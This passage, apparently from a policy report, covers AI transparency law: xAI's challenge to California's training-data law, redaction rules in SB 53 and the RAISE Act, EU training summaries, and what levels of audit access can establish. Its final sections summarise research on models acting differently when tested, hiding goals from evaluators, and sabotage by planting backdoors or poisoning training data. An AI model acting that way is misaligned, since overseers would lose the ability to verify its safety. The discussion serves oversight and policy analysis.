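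Massachusetts replied that the companies had accepted the condition by choosing to sell cigarettes there, much as Monsanto had accepted publication after 1978. The lead opinion rejected the comparison, reasoning that permission to keep selling a lawful product is not a special benefit that a state can grant in exchange for a trade secret. The Supreme Court later took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished Monsanto's case by writing that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". No court has yet ruled on whether chatbots should be treated like pesticides or like raisins under this distinction.

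Courts in California must follow a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. It recently took a narrower view of companies' rights in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), a case about an Oregon law on drug prices. If a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price has risen by 10% or more in a year, the manufacturer must report its costs, its profit and the reasons for the increase. Oregon publishes these reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

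By May 2020, manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. Oregon had never published any of them. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, argued that every possible use of the public-interest exception would be a taking. A district judge agreed and found that all three factors favoured the manufacturers. The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025, holding that none of the factors supported such a broad challenge. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on free speech but agreed with the majority on the takings claim. He reasoned that nobody could reasonably expect absolute protection in Oregon, because its trade secret law had long contained a public-interest exception.

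PhRMA then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy (PhRMA, 2026). In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). The AI company xAI filed a brief supporting the drug manufacturers because it was by then fighting a different disclosure law.

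### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers all systems available to Californians, including free ones, that a developer has released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, whereas California's SB 53, on catastrophic risks, lets companies redact them from the documents it makes them publish.

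The law requires the summary to cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and how the developer cleaned it. The law sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day xAI posted a short summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It maintained that full compliance would require more detail and that the additional detail would reveal them.

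xAI made three claims:

- AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without payment.
- The law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.
- The law is too vague for a company to know what it must publish.

xAI asked Judge Jesus Bernal for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against the company while the case continued. To get one, a company must show that it is likely to win. Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

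xAI did win one preliminary argument. California said that nobody had threatened xAI, so it had no reason to sue. But the state would not promise to leave the company alone, and xAI had made it clear that it did not want to publish any more. PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, explains that Bernal considered this enough to create a credible risk of enforcement.

### Did xAI have a secret to protect?

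Bernal accepted that datasets, and details about them, could in principle be trade secrets. He rejected xAI's claim at this stage because of what his order called "generalized, abstract pleading" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap and argued that the differences matter to competition. But according to PPC Land, it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

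A company may fairly object that it can't describe a secret in a public lawsuit without giving it away. American courts address this by letting parties file sensitive details under seal, which allows the judge to read them without making them public. xAI could describe a particular dataset or cleaning method that way and explain which of the 12 topics would expose it.

Even with better evidence, xAI would have to show that a summary could reveal the secret. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company with a new rule of thumb for choosing training documents, which could disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. AB 2013 also doesn't require a company to disclose how it divides its data between the early and late stages of training, which may be a valuable secret.

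xAI argues first that AB 2013 is a taking "per se", as if the state had seized its land to build a road. A court that agreed would not weigh the three factors at all. Hattingh knows of no company that has ever won such a claim over a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit also declined to treat Oregon's law this way, so xAI's better hope is the ordinary test.

The harm to xAI is hard to judge under that test, because outsiders don't know what it would have to reveal. The public benefit is easier to describe. People could use the dates of the data to see where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and they may be able to identify likely gaps or biases from the sources. Hattingh concedes that some of these benefits are less immediate than those of a food label. A regulator could perhaps secure some of them by reading the details privately.

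The two sides are more evenly matched on whether xAI could have expected to keep information about its datasets secret. xAI began operating in 2023, and the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, so xAI had no specific warning when it assembled its earliest datasets. It says American law had long protected this kind of information. Hattingh replies that states have required companies to disclose facts about their products for just as long, and that California already does so for cleaning products, cookware and pesticides. AI regulation was also so new in 2023 that no developer could safely assume there would be none.

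Monsanto's three periods don't settle xAI's case. California never promised AI developers confidentiality, which makes xAI's position weaker than Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978. But Monsanto had already given its research to the government, while xAI had kept its data private. For datasets that xAI assembled after September 2024, California can say that the company knew the rule and chose to stay in the market. That argument fails for older models, because xAI can't undo their release. *Philip Morris* also suggests that warning a company is not enough if the state offers it nothing in return, though that decision came from a federal appeals court in Boston and doesn't bind Judge Bernal.

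The Oregon ruling weakens xAI's case but may not defeat it. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) complains that the Ninth Circuit held drug manufacturers' expectations unreasonable because their industry is heavily regulated. If that fact was decisive, xAI could reply that AI was barely regulated when the company started. Oregon had also long warned companies of its public-interest exception. On the other hand, PhRMA's members had to report specific figures on costs and profits, while California asks only for a summary.

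### A right to stay silent

xAI's free speech claim doesn't depend on whether it has a trade secret, although it describes its training process as the "secret sauce" behind its models. The company argues that the First Amendment protects a company's choice to say nothing, even about plain facts. If courts accepted the broadest version of this argument, a company could refuse to publish information that is merely embarrassing.

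The outcome depends largely on which test a court applies.

| Test | What California must show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law closely fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Judge Bernal, on the early evidence |
| The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, serves a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome | California's supporters |

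Bernal applied the intermediate test because he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than political or artistic speech. The summaries help people compare products before using them. Bernal found it hard to believe xAI's argument that nobody could evaluate a model from facts about its training data. But he had too little evidence to decide whether California was demanding more than it needed. xAI had to show that it was likely to win on free speech, and he found only a "distinct possibility" that it would.

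xAI says that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. On its reading, the lenient *Zauderer* test is for correcting misleading advertisements and possibly for health and safety warnings. A company that has said nothing about its training data has misled nobody. xAI also warns that if curiosity about a product is enough, states could make Hermès explain how it chooses who may buy a Birkin handbag.

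Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit organisation that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. It points out that the law does not require companies to disclose datasets, algorithms or source code. The definition of commercial speech as speech that proposes a sale comes from cases about what companies chose to say. It fits mandatory labels poorly, because companies must print them whether or not they want to. The comparison has limits, since a shopper with a nut allergy knows how to use an ingredient list, but few people would know what to do with the number of data points in a dataset.

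xAI's worry about where such demands would end is reasonable. At the hearing on xAI's appeal, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer the same thing, according to Popular AI. The intermediate test offers one answer. If a summary is enough to inform buyers, a law demanding the full datasets would go further than necessary and should fail. A judge could also uphold most of AB 2013's topics while reading the duty to name sources narrowly.

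xAI also says that California passed the law partly because of concerns about bias in AI, a politically controversial subject, so the summaries are not "uncontroversial" facts. But as LawAI, a legal research institute, points out, the law doesn't ask companies to report on bias. Bernal also noted that the language xAI relied on came from a trade union body that supported the bill, not from the statute or a legislator.

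Bernal was equally unconvinced that the law was too vague. xAI objected that AB 2013 never defines "dataset", but the company used the word throughout its complaint. A stronger objection is that nobody knows how detailed a high-level summary has to be. Bernal said the evidence was too thin to decide the vagueness claim, and xAI may be able to revive it.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in his court. The appeal judges heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI reports. Developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. The appeal is formally about whether xAI should get temporary relief, so California could win it and still lose the case later.

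The judges' reasons may matter more than the result. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for xAI on free speech could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage to laws other than AB 2013. Even the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to sue to delay such laws. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute therefore supports a more relaxed test, under which governments could usually require accurate information about a commercial product. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that he expected the courts to favour California.

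### What have companies actually published?

The summaries that developers have posted reveal very little. OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Popular AI notes that OpenAI groups the data across its systems instead of describing each model separately, and that it began collecting data around 2018. xAI uses similarly broad groups, including public internet data and material from third parties.

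Anthropic has also posted a summary under the law. It had already listed the same sorts of data in the system cards for its 2025 models: public web pages, data from other companies and paid contractors, conversations with users who had agreed, and data it had generated itself. These categories would fit almost any leading developer, so a rival would learn nothing new from them. Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for a disclosure as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's to contain a trade secret.

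Detailed answers about sources and cleaning methods could help a rival, but answers on the other ten topics would usually help only slightly or not at all.

| What AB 2013 asks about | Could the answer help a rival? |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Yes, if the company names an unusual supplier |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | Slightly, if the company links a dataset to a particular skill |
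| Number of data points | Slightly, but the law accepts ranges |
| Types of data points | Slightly, if the type is unusual |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents, or public domain | No |
| Whether the company bought or licensed the data | No |
| Personal information | No |
| Aggregate consumer information | No |
| Cleaning and other processing, and its purpose | Yes, if the company explains the method, which a summary need not do |
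| Period of collection | Slightly |
| Date of first use | Slightly, because it indicates how long development took |
| Synthetic data | No, unless the company explains how it makes them |

The strongest case for secrecy is for the sources of training data. Popular AI quotes no dataset that xAI fears disclosing, but xAI told the appeal court that even a partial list could show rivals what to collect. Suppose a developer discovers that an obscure archive of engineering manuals makes its model much better at repairing machines. Rivals would know where to get the same data if the developer named the archive. The developer could instead disclose that it used "licensed technical documents", which would reveal almost nothing to rivals but still let the public know that it had paid for some of its data.

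Giving a range can protect the size of a dataset in the same way. Google fears that rivals will combine the amount of training data with other figures to calculate the computing power used to train a model. If a developer disclosed only that it used between one and ten trillion tokens, even a rival who knew the number of weights could only narrow the computing power to a tenfold range. AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose the number of weights or the computing power.

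Summaries this general are also of limited use to the public. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on one of her drawings may learn what kind of source to investigate and when the company was collecting data, but the law does not require a searchable list of works. The answers to the questions about personal information and copyright are more definite, and they are also among the least useful to a rival.

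### How Europe handles a claim of secrecy

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered who should decide whether a company can withhold a trade secret. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency resisted explaining its assessment, citing trade secrecy.

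The Court ruled that the agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, which personal data it had used and how they had led to the result. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough. The agency might meet the requirement by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result, for instance that with a higher income the customer would have got the contract. Such an explanation reveals much less to a rival than the formula would.

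If a company believes that even this would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance.

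Only a person affected by an automated decision has this right, so the public couldn't use it to get a summary of a chatbot's training data. The procedure also depends on officials who understand the material well enough to challenge the company. But a company can't keep information from a customer merely by calling it secret, and it can prove that a secret is genuine without publishing it.

Bernal could use a similar procedure if the case returns to him. xAI could give him, under seal, both the summary it posted and the fuller version it believes AB 2013 requires. He could then compare the two and ask which of the extra details rivals don't already know.

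## What do AI transparency laws let companies withhold?

Legislatures can avoid a fight like xAI's by protecting trade secrets in the law itself, and have done so in three ways. California and New York let companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents they have to publish. Both states and the EU also require companies to give some information to an authority in confidence. For training data, the EU uses a public form with fixed questions, which the European Commission designed so that the answers would not reveal trade secrets. These methods differ mainly in who decides what stays secret. With redactions, the company decides, at least at first.

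### Publishing with redactions

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 170 times the figure AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, like those Zhu studied, that covers catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, these larger developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

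The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. For example, if a framework describes a test of whether a model can help a beginner make a virus, the developer could remove the laboratory steps from the public version to protect public safety. It would have to state what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as it could without revealing that information. It would also have to keep the original text for five years, but would not have to send it to anyone.

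Neither California's nor New York's list of grounds for redaction includes customer confidentiality. An earlier version of New York's law did allow redactions to protect "employee or customer privacy", according to ETO AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. The omission should do customers little harm, because a safety framework doesn't need to include their data, and a company may still redact anything that a privacy law forbids it to publish.

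New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds as SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after insisting on changes that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Polk, 2026). Its redaction clause is nearly identical to SB 53's. New York's law is stricter in that it requires a framework that describes the developer's approach "in detail" and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California.

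New York also dropped a useful check on redactions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 let the state's attorney general ask to see the unredacted document, according to the National Law Review. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, leaves out that power. It does create an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, which may include requiring developers to send the office their frameworks.

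It is unclear how often companies have redacted their frameworks. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that in November 2025 companies were still working out how to protect their trade secrets under SB 53. Many may have had little to remove, since the leading developers had already voluntarily published frameworks written for outsiders.

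A developer can also keep a secret by leaving it out of the framework. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't specify how much detail each one needs. A vague paragraph may therefore comply without any redactions for the developer to justify.

### Does anyone check the redactions?

No official has to check whether a redaction in California or New York is justified. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI similarly objects that enforcement of SB 53 as a whole will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

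Hattingh criticised the redaction clauses in September 2025, when SB 53 and three similar bills in other states were still drafts. He expected companies to use them to hide doubtful trade secrets, because nobody would check the claim. But he was more worried about genuine secrets. If a developer invented a cheap and effective safety test that any competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea, it could lawfully redact the whole test, and an honest auditor would have to approve the redaction. Readers would then be unable to judge whether the test was any good.

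He also warned that generous protection now could make stricter laws harder to pass later. As in Monsanto's case, a court may ask whether a company could reasonably have expected the government not to interfere with its secrets. A state helps create that expectation if it protects every secret, even when lives are at risk.

Hattingh proposed two changes. One is a public-interest exception, under which a company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that people need in order to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The company could still redact the information if publishing it would endanger public safety or national security. The other change is a procedure for challenging redactions:

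1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general assesses them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

American companies already face challenges to their secrecy claims about other products. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals let the government contest these claims, and members of the public can petition it to do so.

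There is a reasonable case for leaving the laws as they are. SB 53 survived partly because its supporters compromised. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments to meet opponents' concerns removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A public-interest exception might also have led to lawsuits like the one against AB 2013.

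The existing rules also limit redactions somewhat. A redaction must be "necessary", so an unjustified one breaks the law, and the attorney general could presumably demand the original in a lawsuit. California bars companies from retaliating against employees who assess these risks and report a violation, who are also the people most likely to know what a redaction hides. New York's law has no such protection.

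The best argument against Hattingh's changes is that if officials could overrule a developer's redactions, the developer might leave the details out of its framework. Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include. To prevent such omissions, a state would also have to specify how much detail it wants.

These objections apply more to the public-interest exception than to the review procedure. Hattingh considers the exception more important, but it is also more likely to destroy a valuable secret and lead to a claim for compensation. An official who reads a redacted passage in private doesn't destroy its value. Few companies are large enough to need checking, and New York's new office could probably start by requiring them to submit their unredacted frameworks.

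### Reporting to an authority in confidence

California's SB 53 lets developers withhold from the public their assessments of the risks of models they run inside the company. Developers instead send a confidential summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made them publish the assessments.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report. Both states exempt these reports from public records requests. California's office may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it must first consider the danger to trade secrets and security.

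Confidentiality makes sense here because an early incident report may describe a flaw that the developer hasn't repaired. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the office to give the legislature and governor an annual report on incidents, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The public will learn much less than the office does, because the annual report must combine the incidents and leave out names. If only one or two developers have reported anything, the office may have to omit nearly all the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

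The authorities may not hear about some serious events either. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign agency copies a developer's weights, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under either law until someone is hurt, and by then it may be too late to prevent misuse.

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power to ask questions. Its Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to:

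- keep technical documentation;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Much of this information stays between the companies and the authorities. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a company may be fined for refusing a request or answering it inaccurately. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

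Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect the information they receive, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must also secure the data against attackers and delete it once they no longer need it.

Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that this article of the Act lets companies obstruct regulators. He says a company can call information confidential with little evidence, while the authority may have to go to court to see it. The Act doesn't define "strictly necessary" or set out a procedure for resolving disputes. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy, after which the authority could examine the material in a secure facility. He says the EU's financial regulators already inspect trading algorithms this way.

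Gauci's criticism goes further than the text of Article 78 supports. Article 78 places duties on the authorities and gives companies no right to refuse a request. Gauci also quotes a phrase about not hindering enforcement, but Article 78 doesn't contain it. He is right that in the Dun & Bradstreet case the Court of Justice left the decision about secrecy to authorities and courts, but Article 78 doesn't contradict this.

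Delay is a more realistic danger. A company could argue that a request goes beyond what is strictly necessary, and the model may be obsolete before the dispute is settled. A time limit like Gauci's would help. Much will depend on how firmly the AI Office acts. So far it prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", which are also confidential, so outsiders may not learn what a company withheld or whether officials accepted its reasons.

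### The EU's form for training data

The AI Act asks for a public summary of training data that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". The summary follows a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025. The Commission explains there that it weighed trade secrets against the public's interests when it chose the questions. The form asks for more detail about publicly available data than about data from private deals.

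| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What it may keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, usually with a link, and a general description of the rest | The names of the smaller ones |
| Data licensed from copyright holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of content (text, images and so on) | Who the copyright holders are, and the terms |
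| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Websites it collected itself | The names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the dates, and the top 10% of sites by amount of content | The other sites, and the individual pages and works |
| Users' data | Whether it used them, and from which of its services | The data themselves |
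| Text or images made by AI | The names of any models on the market that produced them | The method |
| Total size | One of three ranges for each type of content | The exact size, and the proportions of the mixture |

The ranges are broad. For text, the middle one runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, so a rival would learn almost nothing from it. The question about AI-generated data is more revealing. For example, a developer that distilled Claude would have to name Claude.

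Copyright holders wanted developers to disclose more. The European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025) accuses the Commission of giving in to big technology companies at authors' expense. The list of websites helps large publishers, which can look for their own sites. If a developer collected material from ten million sites, the list would contain a million names, but a small blog would probably not be one of them. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell the owner of an unlisted site, on request, whether they used its content.

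The policy organisation Open Future doubts that even a complete form would expose a trade secret. Its paper *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that the big developers all train on much the same public web pages, so their lists of top sites would be nearly identical. This is plausible for the largest sites, and xAI has acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. A list could reveal an unusual site that a developer found especially useful, but only if the site supplied enough text to rank in the top tenth. If the developer had licensed the material instead, it could leave out the supplier's name.

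### How companies filled in the form

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the published summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. An evaluator makes up to 242 checks, such as whether the document gives the developer's contact details, and awards zero, half a point or a full point for each. Important checks carry more weight. The results produce two grades. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade measures whether people can find, understand and act on it.

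By autumn 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. These are the totals from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, with the plus grades included under each letter:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The best grades went mostly to small or publicly funded developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's received C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, while Google's two received C+ and C.

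The lab also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which it could not find one. They include models from IBM and Writer, which had the two highest scores in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The list is preliminary, and one model's summary sometimes covers another, but it suggests that a company can score well on a transparency index and still neglect a particular legal duty.

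A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the researchers counted optional questions as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who answered them. One researcher scored the first five summaries and another then checked the scores, so they did not score those documents independently. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so a well-written false summary could get a good grade. A developer that uses only licensed data has fewer questions to answer. The image company Bria AI scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness without having to name any of its licensors.

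The specific omissions are stronger evidence than the grades. In August the lab reported that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly asks for them (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which edition, so publishers could not check whether their pages were included. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, but did not say whether it had used them.

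Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for these gaps. The Commission had already taken it into account when deciding what to ask for, and which edition of a public archive a developer used is hardly a trade secret. Open Future suggested in December 2025 that developers were waiting for someone else to publish first and did not want to admit how much of the web they had all taken. Fear of copyright lawsuits would also explain why the list of websites is missing.

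The threat of fines seems to have had some effect. The duty to publish began in August 2025 for new models, but by March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate…* (2026). The lab had found only five documents to assess in January, but it had 39 by 7 August, days after the AI Office gained its powers, and 80 by the autumn. Some of the increase reflects new models and more searching, but companies that had published nothing for months also started to publish.

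The lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the AI Office is now investigating whether the summaries comply. Officials can see that a list of websites is missing without learning any secrets. Checking whether a completed list was accurate would be much harder, and the Commission has said that the AI Office will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

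## Can outsiders check a company's claims without full publication?

An auditor with access to a developer's training data could check whether the developer's published list of websites was accurate, without the data being published. A company that discloses information selectively in this way chooses who receives it, what they receive, when they receive it and on what conditions. For example, a company that discovers a new jailbreak could send the exact prompt to other developers immediately, on condition that they keep it secret, and publish a general warning a month later.

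### Using a model without copying it

Selective disclosure works well for facts. A company can tell a regulator how many chips it used and tell nobody else. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that it works badly for a model itself, because anyone who knows enough to put the model to good use also knows enough to misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. This blocked good uses as well as bad ones, and anyone who found substitute code online could use the chatbot for any purpose.

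Shevlane's alternative is structured access, letting outsiders use or study a model through controlled channels without handing it over. The model stays on the developer's computers, as most commercial chatbots already do. The developer sets rules about who may use it and for what, and stops users from altering or rebuilding it, since anyone with their own copy could ignore the rules. If an ability turns out to be dangerous, the developer can withdraw it. Shevlane also suggests limiting how many queries each user can send, though distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs, have found ways around such limits.

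Researchers can study a model's internal activity under the same arrangement. They could send the developer an analysis program, which the developer would run before returning the results. It is hard to decide how detailed the results can safely be, because enough detailed results would reveal the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its internal signals. For example, if a researcher learns that multiplying a signal of 2 by a weight gave 6, the weight must be 3.

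Structured access gives developers a lot of power over who can use AI. Shevlane replies that publishing a model only lets each person use it as they like, without giving the public a say in how others use it. Governments or independent bodies, rather than the developer, could decide who gets access. This is a good answer in principle, but companies still make most of these decisions.

### What each level of access can establish

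In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known outside audits of leading models and found that most had relied on sending prompts and reading the answers. They argued that a rigorous audit needs white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built, tested and released the model.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish |
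|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | That the model has a particular flaw or ability |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each word | The same, often with fewer queries |
| White-box | Inspect the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model | Where a flaw arises, and whether safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability |
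| Outside-the-box | Read the code, documents, training data and internal test results | Whether the company built and tested the model as it says |

Black-box tests can prove that a model has a flaw, but not that it has none. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in response to one prompt in a million. An auditor who tried 10,000 prompts at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing this, but a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would give such advice about 100 times a day. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing prompts likely to cause trouble, but then they mostly find the kinds of failure they thought of.

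Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

White-box access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers that liberal and conservative users get, but can't try every question. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, so it is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to them. The test isn't conclusive, because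 the model may store the information in a form the program can't read.

Hidden goals are harder to rule out. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a goal during testing gives the same answers as a model that never had it. They cite a detector that reads a model's internal activity and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 answers would include 100 deceptive ones. The detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so an auditor would have to investigate about 11 answers to find each real case. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods aren't yet mature enough to verify safety claims on their own.

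Deeper access also carries more risk for the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that black-box access avoids some of the dangers of deeper access. Casper and colleagues think companies can manage those dangers. An auditor could run any analysis on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model with invented data, which the developer would then run on the real model.

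The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Black-box access is enough to check that a model refuses a given list of requests, but someone has to inspect the training data to check that a company removed dangerous biology papers from it.

### Reviewers who read the unredacted report

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passages matter, but a reviewer who has seen the full text can tell them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a good example. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, for instance by planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It gave METR the whole report, including five passages that it removed from the public version. METR asked four questions about the redactions:

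- What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Did it give the right reason?
- Did it strike a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's?
- Did the missing passages matter to any of METR's disagreements with the report?

METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat, and that the public would have learned little more about the risk. However, METR found that one of the four passages Anthropic had removed to protect intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself.

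METR criticised the report's reasoning too. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it was not convinced that Anthropic's tests would detect bad goals if Claude tried to hide them. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of what the model could do on its own was a small employee survey, which METR thought might miss worrying new abilities.

The public learns less from a review like this about what a company left out of its report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften an objection. METR marked where this happened, but readers can't see the answers, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them.

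Reviewers can also show how a company responds to criticism. When METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report in May, it published both its original review and an updated one, written in anticipation of changes to the public report. Readers could compare the two to see which of METR's opinions had changed.

In California and New York, an official or an approved reviewer could publish a similar verdict on each redaction in a company's safety framework.

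### Working inside the company

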